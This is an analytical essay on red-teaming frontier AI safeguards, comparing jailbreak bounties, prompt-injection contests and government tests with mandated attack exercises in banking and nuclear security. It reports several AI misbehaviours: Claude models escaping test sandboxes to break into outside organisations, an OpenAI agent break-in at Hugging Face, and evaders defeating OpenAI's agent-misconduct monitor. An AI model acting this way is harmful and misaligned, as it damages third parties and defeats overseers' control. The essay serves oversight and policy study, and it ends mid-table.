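Four private red-teaming organisations attacked Astra's safeguards before its release. Their grey-box testing interface showed which stage of the defences had blocked an attack, so they could work on one stage at a time. OpenAI judged a jailbreak first by how much forbidden behaviour it unlocked, and then by whether the model remained capable, because some jailbreaks impair a model so much that it is no longer useful. None of the four organisations found a jailbreak that met these criteria.

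OpenAI does not name the organisations or report their hours, number of attempts or pay, or whether a success earned more. Readers therefore cannot calculate even the loose upper bound that 300 recorded failures would provide. It is also unclear how this result fits with the in-house search, which did find jailbreaks. OpenAI may have fixed those weaknesses before the outsiders began, the outsiders may have needed more access, or the in-house jailbreaks may not have met the severity criteria. The first explanation would be reassuring about the safeguards, while the second would suggest the outside test was too weak.

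SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested Astra and Sol with a mix of harmless requests and requests that a model should refuse. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol. It also blocked 4.7% of the harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. These results are useful evidence about which requests OpenAI has chosen to block, but they do not show how well the safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to get around them.

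Gray Swan, a company that develops attacks on AI systems, tested Astra's resistance to prompt injection with 1,810 attacks selected from contests held earlier in 2026. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one attack succeeding was 8.5% for Astra and 27% for Sol. OpenAI's own test of hidden instructions showed a larger improvement. Resistance per attempt rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell to about one eighteenth of its previous level, compared with about one third in Gray Swan's test.

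The two tests use different units, but a rough conversion is possible if attempts are independent:

Earlier model: 1 − 0.9623¹⁵ ≈ 44%

Astra: 1 − 0.9979¹⁵ ≈ 3%

OpenAI's test was therefore apparently harder than Gray Swan's for the earlier model and easier for Astra. The likely reason is that Astra had been trained against similar attacks, since OpenAI's test used GPT-Red, the automated attacker whose methods OpenAI also uses in training. The comparison does not prove this, because the set-ups differed in other ways, but it illustrates why a regulator should want results from attackers that the developer did not train against.

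Outside testers often have little time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and noted that it had done so in a relatively short time. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates. Early access gives testers more time, but findings from early versions describe a system that customers will never use.

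A successful attack is just as convincing when the test is short. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the internal system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misconduct. They found several new vulnerabilities.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company uses varied external testing. Variety helps because different attackers have different ideas. But a ranking based on variety can favor a company that hires many testers for a few days each, even though one team might learn more in two months.

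### Government institutes

The United States government first obtained formal access to frontier models through agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported that the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would receive major new models before and after their release. The British AI Security Institute does similar work and has published one of the few measures of how hard a safeguard is to defeat.

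According to the British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later, roughly forty times as long. They still found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

Expert time shows regulators how much effort an attack takes, which a success rate does not. The increase is large enough to suggest real progress, but it comes from only two models. Practice may have made the experts faster, in which case the figures understate the improvement. But if developers had fixed the weaknesses these experts reported, the later model may have become harder for them than for a newcomer with different ideas. Seven hours of work would hardly deter a group prepared to spend months on a weapon.

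In 2026, the institute attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over several turns. For its next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI added filters that read the model's internal activity. It also improved its protection against universal jailbreaks and credits intensive automated red teaming for the improvement.

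The institutes' work with OpenAI in 2025 was closer to continuous testing than to a pre-launch test. According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), the British institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards in May, including those of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, in a programme not tied to a single release. In September, OpenAI said the British team had submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes to how it enforced its policies, and further training of its filters.

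CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Its experts combined them with an attack on the AI model and could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The two institutes also attacked the filters on Anthropic's models. Anthropic reported that one universal jailbreak had led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

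Government testers have no financial stake in a launch, and they can draw on colleagues who know about weapons and intelligence. They also publish enough for outsiders to learn that a safeguard failed, without explaining how to repeat the attack. Their main weakness is that companies give them access voluntarily. A company that disliked the results could offer less access next time, so an institute that wants to test the next model has a reason to be tactful.

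### Bounties and open contests

Contests address the problem of incentives by paying contestants who break the system. The table compares two tests of Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which filter a chatbot's inputs and outputs, with a contest on AI agents that Gray Swan ran with the British institute. All the contestants had black-box access.

| | Anthropic's bounty, results published early 2025 | Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | Gray Swan's agent contest, March and April 2025 |
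|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 183 active participants | 339 participants | Nearly 2,000 participants |
| Effort | More than 3,000 hours over two months | About 3,700 hours and 300,000 messages in one week | 1.8 million attempts |
| Reward | Up to $15,000 | $55,000 paid in total | About $170,000 in prizes |
| Break | One jailbreak that gets detailed answers to ten forbidden questions | Passing eight levels, with a larger prize for doing so with a universal jailbreak | Making an agent violate a rule of its scenario |
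| Result | No universal jailbreak | Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak | More than 60,000 successes, with violations by all 22 models |

Anthropic's two results don't show that a public contest is a stronger test than a smaller bounty, because the attackers and the filter both changed between them and nobody can tell which change mattered more. The filter in the bounty refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so the engineers built a more practical one for the public challenge.

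The public challenge was useful because participants broke the filter. Anthropic learned of a universal jailbreak about three months before it launched Claude Opus 4 with protections of this kind. In May 2025, it offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated version of the filter. Cunningham and colleagues later reported on a newer design that needed much less compute. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no jailbreak got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

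OpenAI used the same approach in April 2026, when it announced a public bounty for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 (F41LUR3-F1R57, *AI Safety Research Digest*, 2026). The digest infers that OpenAI thought such a jailbreak might exist. The British institute's success against the model's cyber safeguards suggests that this was realistic.

In the Gray Swan contest, about 3.3% of attempts succeeded, but every model failed at least once. The contest also produced a large collection of attacks for later use. Anthropic's system cards cover an external benchmark of attacks on agents, tests by adaptive attackers, and a live bug bounty. Such a benchmark makes it easy to compare models, at least until developers train against it.

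A bounty attracts people who would rather have the prize than use or sell the jailbreak, so it may miss the attackers who matter most, although organisers can recruit people with similar skills. Organisers must also choose questions that are safe to show hundreds of strangers. The contest therefore tests the filter on substitutes for the dangerous questions, and a filter that catches the substitutes may miss an unfamiliar question about a virus.

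### Which figures are comparable

VentureBeat compared several of the companies' red-team figures. Anthropic had reported that its model prevented 96% of prompt injections when using tools, while a test by Fujitsu had found GPT-5 vulnerable to about 20% of injection attacks. These figures don't support a ranking of the two models, because different people ran the attacks using different methods. VentureBeat acknowledges that the metrics differ.

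The same care is necessary with the other figures.

| Figures | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| Gray Swan's 8.5% for Astra and 27% for Sol | Astra resists these attacks better, because both models faced the same attacks and the same number of attempts. |
| OpenAI's 91.5% for Astra and 59% for Sol on cyber jailbreaks | Astra resists many attacks written to defeat older models. The size of the improvement is unreliable. |
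| The British institute's ten minutes and seven hours | One expert team found the later model much harder to jailbreak for biological misuse. |
| The British institute's seven hours and the 3,700 hours of Anthropic's challenge | Nothing about which system is stronger. |

The last pair of figures could mislead readers because both are in hours and both attacks ended in a universal jailbreak, but they measure different things. The 3,700 hours include the time of everyone who took part, most of whom never passed all the levels, while the seven hours are the time experts spent on a successful attack. If the winner of Anthropic's challenge worked for 30 hours, the figure comparable with the institute's would be closer to 30 than 3,700.

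Regulators could make such figures comparable without publishing any jailbreak by requiring each report to give the hours a successful attacker needed, the total hours of all attackers, their level of access, and the share of harmful requests that the jailbreak unlocked. They could also send the same team to several developers, which would remove differences in skill between teams.

### Testing again after a repair

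A single test before release leaves the company with a list of weaknesses. It does not tell the company whether its repairs worked. Suppose a filter has ten separate weaknesses, and a team has a 30% chance of finding each one in a month. On average, the team finds three. If the engineers repair them perfectly and the team tries again, it finds about two of the remaining seven. A third month reduces the number left to between three and four:

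10 × 0.7³ ≈ 3.4

The repeated tests therefore halve the seven weaknesses that would have remained after one test, and the falling number of discoveries is some evidence of progress. But real repairs are imperfect and can create new weaknesses. The number of discoveries also falls when a team runs out of ideas, even if many weaknesses remain.

A company can tell these explanations apart by bringing in new attackers. OpenAI values its long relationships with its private testers because they learn how its safeguards work and refine their methods over several launches. This familiarity makes attackers faster, but it may also keep them attacking in the same style while the developer becomes good at defending against it. A sensible programme would keep some experienced testers and replace others.

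Sinha and colleagues point out that engineers can often fix an ordinary software vulnerability with a small change to the code, but many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, and blocking one jailbreak leaves related ones open. They recommend reporting such a weakness as a class, with each specific attack as a member, and surrounding the model with other defences that make attacks take more effort. Repeated tests can then measure whether the effort required is rising, as the British institute's tests did.

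OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model the company built to work on difficult problems for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring. These failures came from the model's own conduct, not from jailbreaks, but a safeguard can also fail after passing its tests if users try something the testers did not.

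### Tests that caused harm

A test of hacking ability requires a model that will attempt to hack. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* explains that evaluators sometimes weaken or remove the controls that normally prevent hacking. They then need to run the model in an isolated environment with simulated targets.

This isolation failed when misconfigured test environments let Claude models reach the open internet. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed the resulting break-ins at three outside organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. The victims had not agreed to take part in any test.

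Anthropic paused external cyber security evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, some internal testing. It strengthened its test infrastructure and set new requirements for outside organisations before the evaluations resumed. METR, which had already examined the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents, also began investigating these incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

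Sinha and colleagues had earlier observed that AI red teams lack the formal rules of engagement that govern conventional penetration tests. Such rules, which specify in advance which systems testers may attack, would help here, but they bind only the people who agree to them. A human tester who sees that a server belongs to a stranger can be expected to stop, but an AI agent may keep going. These tests therefore need technical barriers as well as rules, and someone has to try to breach the barriers before the main test starts.

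A model that can break out of a badly configured test could also do damage in a customer's network. The company needs to know this before release, which is a reason to run these tests despite the danger. During Anthropic's halt, outsiders could not supply evidence of this risk in its unreleased models. This is a reason to separate hacking tests from attacks on a chatbot's filter. Most filter attacks need no access to outside computers, so an accident in a hacking test need not interrupt them.

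### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Evaluators with that access could resolve questions left open by a system card by reading the log of an automated attack, checking whether engineers had repaired every weakness, and confirming that the product uses the filter that the testers attacked.

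Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, raised doubts about independence. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. A consulting company with a larger partnership could lose much more for being too critical than an evaluator that loses only the income from a contract.

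METR's arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, is stronger. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what they cover. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* adds that evaluators are supposed to be independent and may not, for example, hold shares in the developer or receive funding from it. Direct payment to Accenture is hard to reconcile with that condition.

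Not every evaluator gets these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR was the only evaluator in the highest when the scheme began. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has a legitimate reason for caution, since a full account could help someone build a weapon. But a right to remove dangerous passages would meet that concern. Requiring permission to publish also allows the company to suppress an embarrassing conclusion.

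METR had already tried a way of handling this problem when it assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens by stating that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers cannot check the redacted material, but they know that METR has seen it and has staked its reputation on the statement.

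UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared its scheme to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and that banks get whole teams of examiners. He is right that six people will leave much unread, but they can still find serious faults if they choose where to look, as two people did in OpenAI's monitoring system. The comparison also fails because a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot choose its examiners or end the arrangement.

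*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a critical review by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. A six-person team from Apollo has four months to examine whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the models' internal workings.

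The terms for Apollo's reports partly protect unfavourable findings. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. However, Apollo may publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which would alert readers to a problem but might not tell them what it was.

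thezvi welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, can speak only to certain people, and have no mandate to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR's assignment is also narrower than the one it had proposed. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar complaints. In OpenAI's defence, a limited first phase could expose practical problems before the company opens more of its systems, and it intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027.

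So far, little of this work has involved attacking the safeguards that stop outsiders from getting dangerous help. OpenAI's first assessments focus on how models behave during training and internal use. By early November, METR had published reviews of the misalignment and automated research sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Of the planned work, only Faculty's, which Anthropic pays for, explicitly includes adversarial testing.

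## Compulsory attack exercises in banking and nuclear security

AI developers can still largely choose which outsiders attack their models. By contrast, the law requires large banks in the European Union and nuclear power plants in the United States to undergo mock attacks, normally at least every three years, and a public authority supervises or runs the exercise.

### How a bank comes under attack

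The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires all but the smallest financial firms to test the systems behind their critical functions every year. They can use ordinary methods such as vulnerability scans and code reviews. Firms that the authorities select must also undergo a threat-led penetration test, an attack exercise on live systems that imitates the methods of real attackers. They must do this every three years, unless the authority shortens or lengthens the interval.

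*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed rules. They follow TIBER-EU, a framework for such tests that the European Central Bank first published in 2018. The tests are compulsory for systemically important banks, the largest insurers, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the two previous years. An authority can exempt a firm whose risks do not justify the test.

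| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The authority notifies the firm, which proposes the functions to attack. The authority approves them. | Up to six months |
| Threat intelligence | An outside company studies who might attack the firm and how. | Usually about four weeks |
| Attack | The testers try to reach agreed targets. | At least 12 weeks |
| Replay | Attackers and defenders go through the attack together. | Within ten weeks of its end |
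| Repair plan | The firm explains how it will fix each weakness. | Within eight weeks of the authority accepting the test reports |

A firm that uses all the time allowed and runs an attack of the minimum length needs about 60 weeks, not counting the authority's approvals, whereas the Italian vehicle procedure takes at most 17 days.

In a test of a bank's payment system, the testers might try to alter a payment without anyone noticing. Inside the bank, only the management board and a small "control team" know of the test, and they refer to it by a code name. The security staff who defend the bank, known as the blue team, are not told. The European Commission explains that staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual, which would change the result. Evaluation awareness in AI models, where a model recognises that it is being tested, can affect results in the same way.

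The threat intelligence company looks for material that a real attacker could use, such as leaked passwords, employees' posts, or data for sale on criminal markets. It then proposes attack scenarios, and the head of the control team selects at least three. At most one of those may be based on a speculative future threat. The company's scenarios must include an interruption of service, corrupted data and a breach of confidentiality. The company must be independent of the bank, even if the bank uses its own staff as testers.

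An outside attack team needs a leader with at least five years' experience of such tests and two more members with two years each. Together they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. These banking rules are stricter than the AI Code of Practice, which accepts a doctorate instead of experience in attacking systems, but they do not require the earlier attacks to have succeeded. The largest banks may use only outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff with the authority's permission but must hire outsiders for every third test, or once every nine years at the normal interval.

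If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login to the internal network. This keeps one strong defence from hiding weaknesses behind it. A bank whose outer defences hold for ten weeks can still learn what a bribed employee could do. The testers' report must list every leg-up, so readers can tell which obstacles the testers overcame without help. Attacking an AI model's filter separately also keeps a strong defence from hiding a weak one.

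The bank's control team, the testers, the intelligence company and the authority's test managers must agree on when the attack ends. An AI provider that follows the Code can make this decision alone.

Attacking live systems is risky because a mistake could interrupt real payments. The head of the control team may suspend the test, and the testers may not attack systems outside the agreed scope. Their tools must have a "kill switch" for this purpose. The AI hacking tests of 2026 also needed this kind of technical barrier.

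The test can extend to the bank's suppliers. If a supplier supports a critical function, its contract must require it to cooperate. A company that supplies an AI model for such a function could therefore already be required to take part. But the testers would look for ways to harm the bank, and would have no reason to check whether the model gives instructions for growing a virus.

### Replay, repair and attestation

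Within four weeks of the end of the attack, the testers must report which targets they reached or missed and which methods worked or failed. The defenders, who now learn that the attack was a test, write their own report with the log entries for every step they detected. Both sides then replay the attack and try variations together, including some that the testers could not attempt earlier.

Comparing the two reports can change the diagnosis. The testers may think that nobody noticed them copying a password file, while the logs contain an alarm that nobody answered. In that case, the bank needs to improve its response to alarms, and a better detector would not help. An AI provider could make the same comparison to learn which jailbreaks its monitoring had flagged and how its staff responded.

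The repair plan must give the cause of each weakness, the remedy, the people responsible, the expected completion date and the risk of doing nothing. DORA also requires the firm to check that it has fully addressed every weakness, but it does not require outside attackers to test the repaired system, so they might not do so until the next test, three years later.

At the end, the authority issues an attestation that the firm carried out the test according to the rules, so that authorities in other countries can accept it. The attestation must include the dates, the functions tested, the length of the attack and the documents the authority examined. It need not include the result, and a bank can receive one even if the attackers reached every target.

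This would be a serious defect in a certificate of security, but it makes the test more honest. A bank does not lose its attestation by failing, so it has less reason to hire weak attackers or dispute their findings. A car maker that could lose an approval has a much stronger reason to want an easy test. The authority, but not the bank's customers, learns the result from a separate summary of the targets reached, the weaknesses and the causes of successful attacks.

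A conflict of interest remains because the bank chooses and pays the testers. The authority can reject a team that does not meet the requirements, but a qualified team may still test less rigorously because it hopes to keep the client.

### What the British tests have found

British regulators have run a similar programme, CBEST, for longer. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) marked the programme's tenth anniversary. The regulators publish the main lessons each year without naming firms, so that others can learn from them.

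The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) draws on 13 assessments. The testers most often imitated state attackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders, but many of the weaknesses they exploited were basic, such as unpatched software, weak passwords and passwords stored in spreadsheets. Some helpdesks made little or no effort to check who was calling. Some firms did not separate their critical systems from the rest of the network, which made it easier for an attacker to move around.

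*UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*, American Banker's report on the review, notes that firms had left flaws unpatched even though they were listed in public databases. The firms knew what to do but had not done it everywhere, so they did not need a more imaginative list of threats. A review of their security policies might not have revealed the problem.

The review counts 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. This figure is hard to interpret because a tactic is a stage of an attack, such as getting in or moving to another system, and one break-in can involve many. The Bank of England does not report how many attempts failed, how long the successful ones took or how many firms lost control of a critical system. The review is useful to a security team deciding what to repair, but it does not show how robust British banks are.

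The same firms also rated their own ability to collect and use threat intelligence, and on average their scores exceeded their targets in every area. These ratings are compatible with the test results, since a bank can be well informed about criminals and still have weak passwords. But they suggest that an authority relying on self-assessment would have had a more favorable view of the firms.

The Bank of England advises firms not only to put a repair in place but to check that it works and reduces their exposure. UN Regulation No. 155 likewise leaves open the possibility that a measure is present but not effective. The Bank also strongly encourages firms to change testing companies between assessments, which makes a testing company less dependent on pleasing one client. The regulators will ask firms that do not change companies to explain why.

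### The attacker that a nuclear plant must withstand

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines an attacker, called the design-basis threat, that every plant must be able to withstand. It does not commission new threat intelligence for each plant. The definition covers the attacker's characteristics, equipment, methods and tactics, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025. Two fuel facilities must also be able to stop an attacker who wants to steal nuclear material.

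In a design-basis threat, the NRC fixes the attacker's means and lets inspectors look for the best attack within them, whereas the vehicle regulation lists attacks but leaves the attacker's skill and effort open. A plant therefore cannot excuse a defeat by arguing that the attack was not listed, and inspectors cannot fail it for losing to an attacker with far greater means than the NRC specified. The NRC keeps the details secret, so the public cannot judge whether the specified attacker is strong enough.

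The NRC tests this requirement through force-on-force inspections. Inspectors first tour the site, study where the guards are posted and play through attacks on a model of the plant. They then act as adaptive attackers by writing scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with technical help from serving members of the US special operations forces.

In the second phase, a mock attack force carries out the scenarios with simulated weapons and explosives. It tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the pool of spent fuel. One group of guards takes part while another continues to protect the plant.

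The NRC rates an exercise effective if the guards successfully carry out the plant's approved protective strategy. It rates an exercise marginal if the attackers disable part of a complete set of vital equipment but the guards prevent the loss of the whole set. An exercise is ineffective if the plant does not show that it can carry out its strategy effectively, and indeterminate if a problem with the exercise makes the outcome impossible to judge.

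The NRC carried out 18 force-on-force inspections in 2025, the same number as in 2023, according to Nuclear News' *NRC publishes report to Congress on security findings* (2024). Each inspection should include two exercises, but bad weather and a lapse in government funding led to three cancellations. Of the remaining 33 exercises, 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective.

The 2025 results are better evidence about plants in general than about any single plant. A plant that would lose one exercise in four would still have about a 56% chance (0.75²) of winning both exercises in an inspection, and it would then normally have three years until the next inspection. The inspectors' tour and their discussions with the guards may reveal the weakness, but the mock attack results alone often would not.

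From 2018 to 2025, the NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises, with no more than two in any year. All eight resulted in "Green" findings, the lowest of four levels, which means very low security significance. The regulator need take no further action on a Green finding once the plant has corrected the fault. Outsiders cannot easily tell why losing a mock attack should have so little significance. The fault may have been narrow and easy to correct, but the NRC keeps the details in a non-public part of the report.

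Other inspections can find more faults than mock attacks do. In 2025, force-on-force inspections, which use mock attacks, produced five findings, while 26 cyber security inspections produced 41 and 53 reviews of changes to security plans produced none. But a mock attack also shows whether the guards, barriers, alarms and plans work together.

### Notice, hired attackers and the cuts of 2026

Critics have long objected that plants know when a mock attack is coming. The NRC's report does not specify how much notice plants receive, but a plant could hardly provide a second group of guards without advance notice. It can therefore rehearse, and perhaps put its best guards on duty. Some warning is unavoidable because a surprise assault on armed guards could get people killed. A bank can more safely keep its test secret from its defenders.

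Critics also object that the industry supplies the attackers. In 2004, the security company Wackenhut provided the mock attack force while also guarding about half of the plants, so a convincing attack could embarrass its own guards. Congress responded in 2005 by requiring the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results. The NRC's control over the scenarios also partly addresses the objection, because the attackers have less room to go easy on a plant if the regulator decides what they try.

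The NRC's control over the scenarios may soon shrink. In February 2026, its *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed giving plants a larger part in developing them and changing how the agency describes the outcomes. According to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026), plants would write the scenarios subject to the NRC's approval, and annual force-on-force inspection hours would fall from 287 to between 149 and 170.

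The commissioners went further than their staff. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that they decided in April to phase out NRC-led drills. Once the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the agency will observe a single exercise that the plant conducts itself, and the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) calls for a transition plan by June of that year. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that two new annual inspections will replace eight of the 11 existing security inspection procedures.

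The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* defends the changes by arguing that 25 years of experience allow the agency to concentrate on the most important issues and pursue the same goals with about half the resources. It also cites a 2024 law and a 2025 presidential order directing the agency to become more efficient.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began leading attack exercises at nuclear plants in 1991, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 Congress required them at every plant every three years, according to Oil & Gas 360's *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency-led commando drills at plants*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* blames the latest cuts to NRC oversight on pressure from the industry and the Trump administration. It argues that a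 decade of concessions had already undone some of the improvements made after the 2001 attacks, and that the cuts reduce oversight to its level on 10 September 2001.

An exercise can still have value when the plant runs it. Under DORA, banks run their own tests, and the authority approves the scope, the testers and the attack plan. A good transition plan could give the NRC similar control. But the change to a single exercise weakens the evidence whoever runs it. A plant that loses one exercise in four would win a single exercise 75% of the time, but would win both of two exercises only 56% of the time.

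Less oversight also makes good results harder to interpret. Security inspections produced 64 findings in 2025, 48% fewer than in 2024, although the number of inspections fell only from 180 to 162. The NRC attributes the drop largely to fewer findings in areas such as cyber security and access control, and partly to a change in its inspection style. In June 2025, it also told inspectors to examine only the minimum number of samples unless a plant performed badly. Plants may have become more secure, or inspectors may have missed problems because they examined fewer samples.

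### Whether the exercises improve security

No study seems to have shown that these exercises made banks or nuclear plants more secure. The Bank of England says CBEST improves resilience, and the NRC calls its exercises the most realistic evaluation short of an actual attack. Both claims are plausible, but neither regulator's reports compare tested firms or plants with similar untested ones.

The published results show no clear trend either. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) said that the findings "again" highlighted the importance of basic security, and the 2025 review found basic weaknesses once more. Firms may be repairing individual faults without changing the habits that cause them, the regulators may have tested different firms, or attackers may always use the easiest way in. Eight ineffective nuclear exercises in eight years are too few to show improvement or decline,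 and the inspectors choose new scenarios each time.

Researchers could learn more by giving successive test teams the same target and comparing how long each team takes. They could also compare payment companies just above DORA's €150 billion threshold with those just below it, but there may be too few such companies for a firm answer. Armed attacks on American nuclear plants are so rare that counting them would reveal nothing about the exercises.

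There is better evidence for the more modest claim that the exercises find real weaknesses that the firms had not repaired. If a bank then stops its helpdesk from resetting passwords for strangers, and somebody checks that the change works, that route is harder for an attacker to use. How much this protects the bank depends on how many other routes remain.

### What could carry over to AI models

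The most useful feature to borrow from these sectors would be an attacker defined in law. The AI Office could require every provider's virus filter to withstand three experienced jailbreakers and a trained biologist who have 12 weeks, ordinary customer accounts and no inside help. A provider could then no longer make its test easy by assuming that the attacker is a curious student. The Code of Practice already describes the attackers who might try to steal a model in similar detail, so its drafters evidently thought such a definition was possible.

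The nuclear definition would need some changes to suit chatbots. A reactor has to withstand one group at one time and place, whereas thousands of people can attack a chatbot at once, and a successful jailbreak can spread within hours. The definition should therefore cover the combined effort of many attackers, including automated ones. It would also go out of date sooner, so, as in the banking rules, an outside company could survey the latest jailbreaks before each test and propose scenarios on top of the legal minimum.

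An authority could also oversee each test without carrying it out. The provider would pay the testers, while the AI Office would approve the scenarios, the team, its access and the end date. The European Commission considers it valuable to have at least two test managers for each bank test. With two managers per test, testing ten AI providers once a year would require 20 assignments, which fewer than 20 people could share. This seems feasible for the AI Office if some of its staff know enough about attacks to recognise a weak plan.

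It is less clear whether a model should be able to fail its test. Banks can fail theirs without losing the attestation because the tests are meant to help them learn and make repairs, and closing a large bank over a weak password would do more harm than good. If a model's filter lets through instructions for growing a virus, that may be a reason to keep the model off the market. The AI Office would then need a pass-or-fail result, as the NRC does. But a test that can delay a launch gives the provider a strong reason to hire lenient attackers, so the Office should choose the team itself or at least rotate the companies.

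Compulsory repair would be easy to apply to frontier AI, and a retest would cost less than in either of the older sectors. A provider can often change a filter within days, and the same attackers could test the change a week later. The three-year interval would be too long, because a provider that adjusts its filter every month would release 36 versions between two tests. The rules should instead require a new test after a significant change or when a new method of attack appears.

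Most of the testing could also be done outside the live service. A bank cannot exactly copy its staff, suppliers and old computer systems, but a provider can copy a model and its filter before release. Testers can then attack the copy as hard as they like without disturbing customers. Some safeguards, such as suspending accounts or having staff review suspicious conversations, work only in the live service. Testing those requires a bank-style exercise after release, without warning the monitoring staff.

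Attacks on an AI model would be harder to score than attacks in either sector. It is clear whether a bank's testers altered the payment, or whether the mock attackers at a reactor reached the vital equipment. But the authority needs an expert to judge whether a chatbot's answer would really help someone grow a virus, and nobody can safely confirm that judgement by following the instructions. The provider and the attackers may therefore disagree about whether an attack succeeded, so the authority would have to settle before the test how complete and accurate an answer must be to count, and who decides.

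## Audits and safety cases as substitutes for attack

A serious attack on a virus filter takes skilled people several weeks, and experts may then disagree about whether it succeeded. A regulator could instead ask the provider for a written argument that the filter is good enough, or send an auditor to check the provider's procedures. Neither necessarily replaces an attack, because both can draw on attacks already carried out. They are evidence of robustness only to the extent that their conclusions rest on such attacks.

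### The parts of a safety case

The written argument is usually a safety case, as in the new rules for driverless vehicles. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for the misuse of AI models. In an inability case, the provider argues that the model lacks the knowledge or skill to help with the harm. In a control case, the provider argues that safeguards prevent the harm even though the model could help. Once a provider finds that its model can help someone grow a dangerous virus when the safeguards are removed, it can make only a control case, which depends on how robust those safeguards are.

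A safety case consists of a claim, evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. A good one also records the doubts that could defeat it, which specialists call defeaters. A very small case for the virus filter might look like this.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
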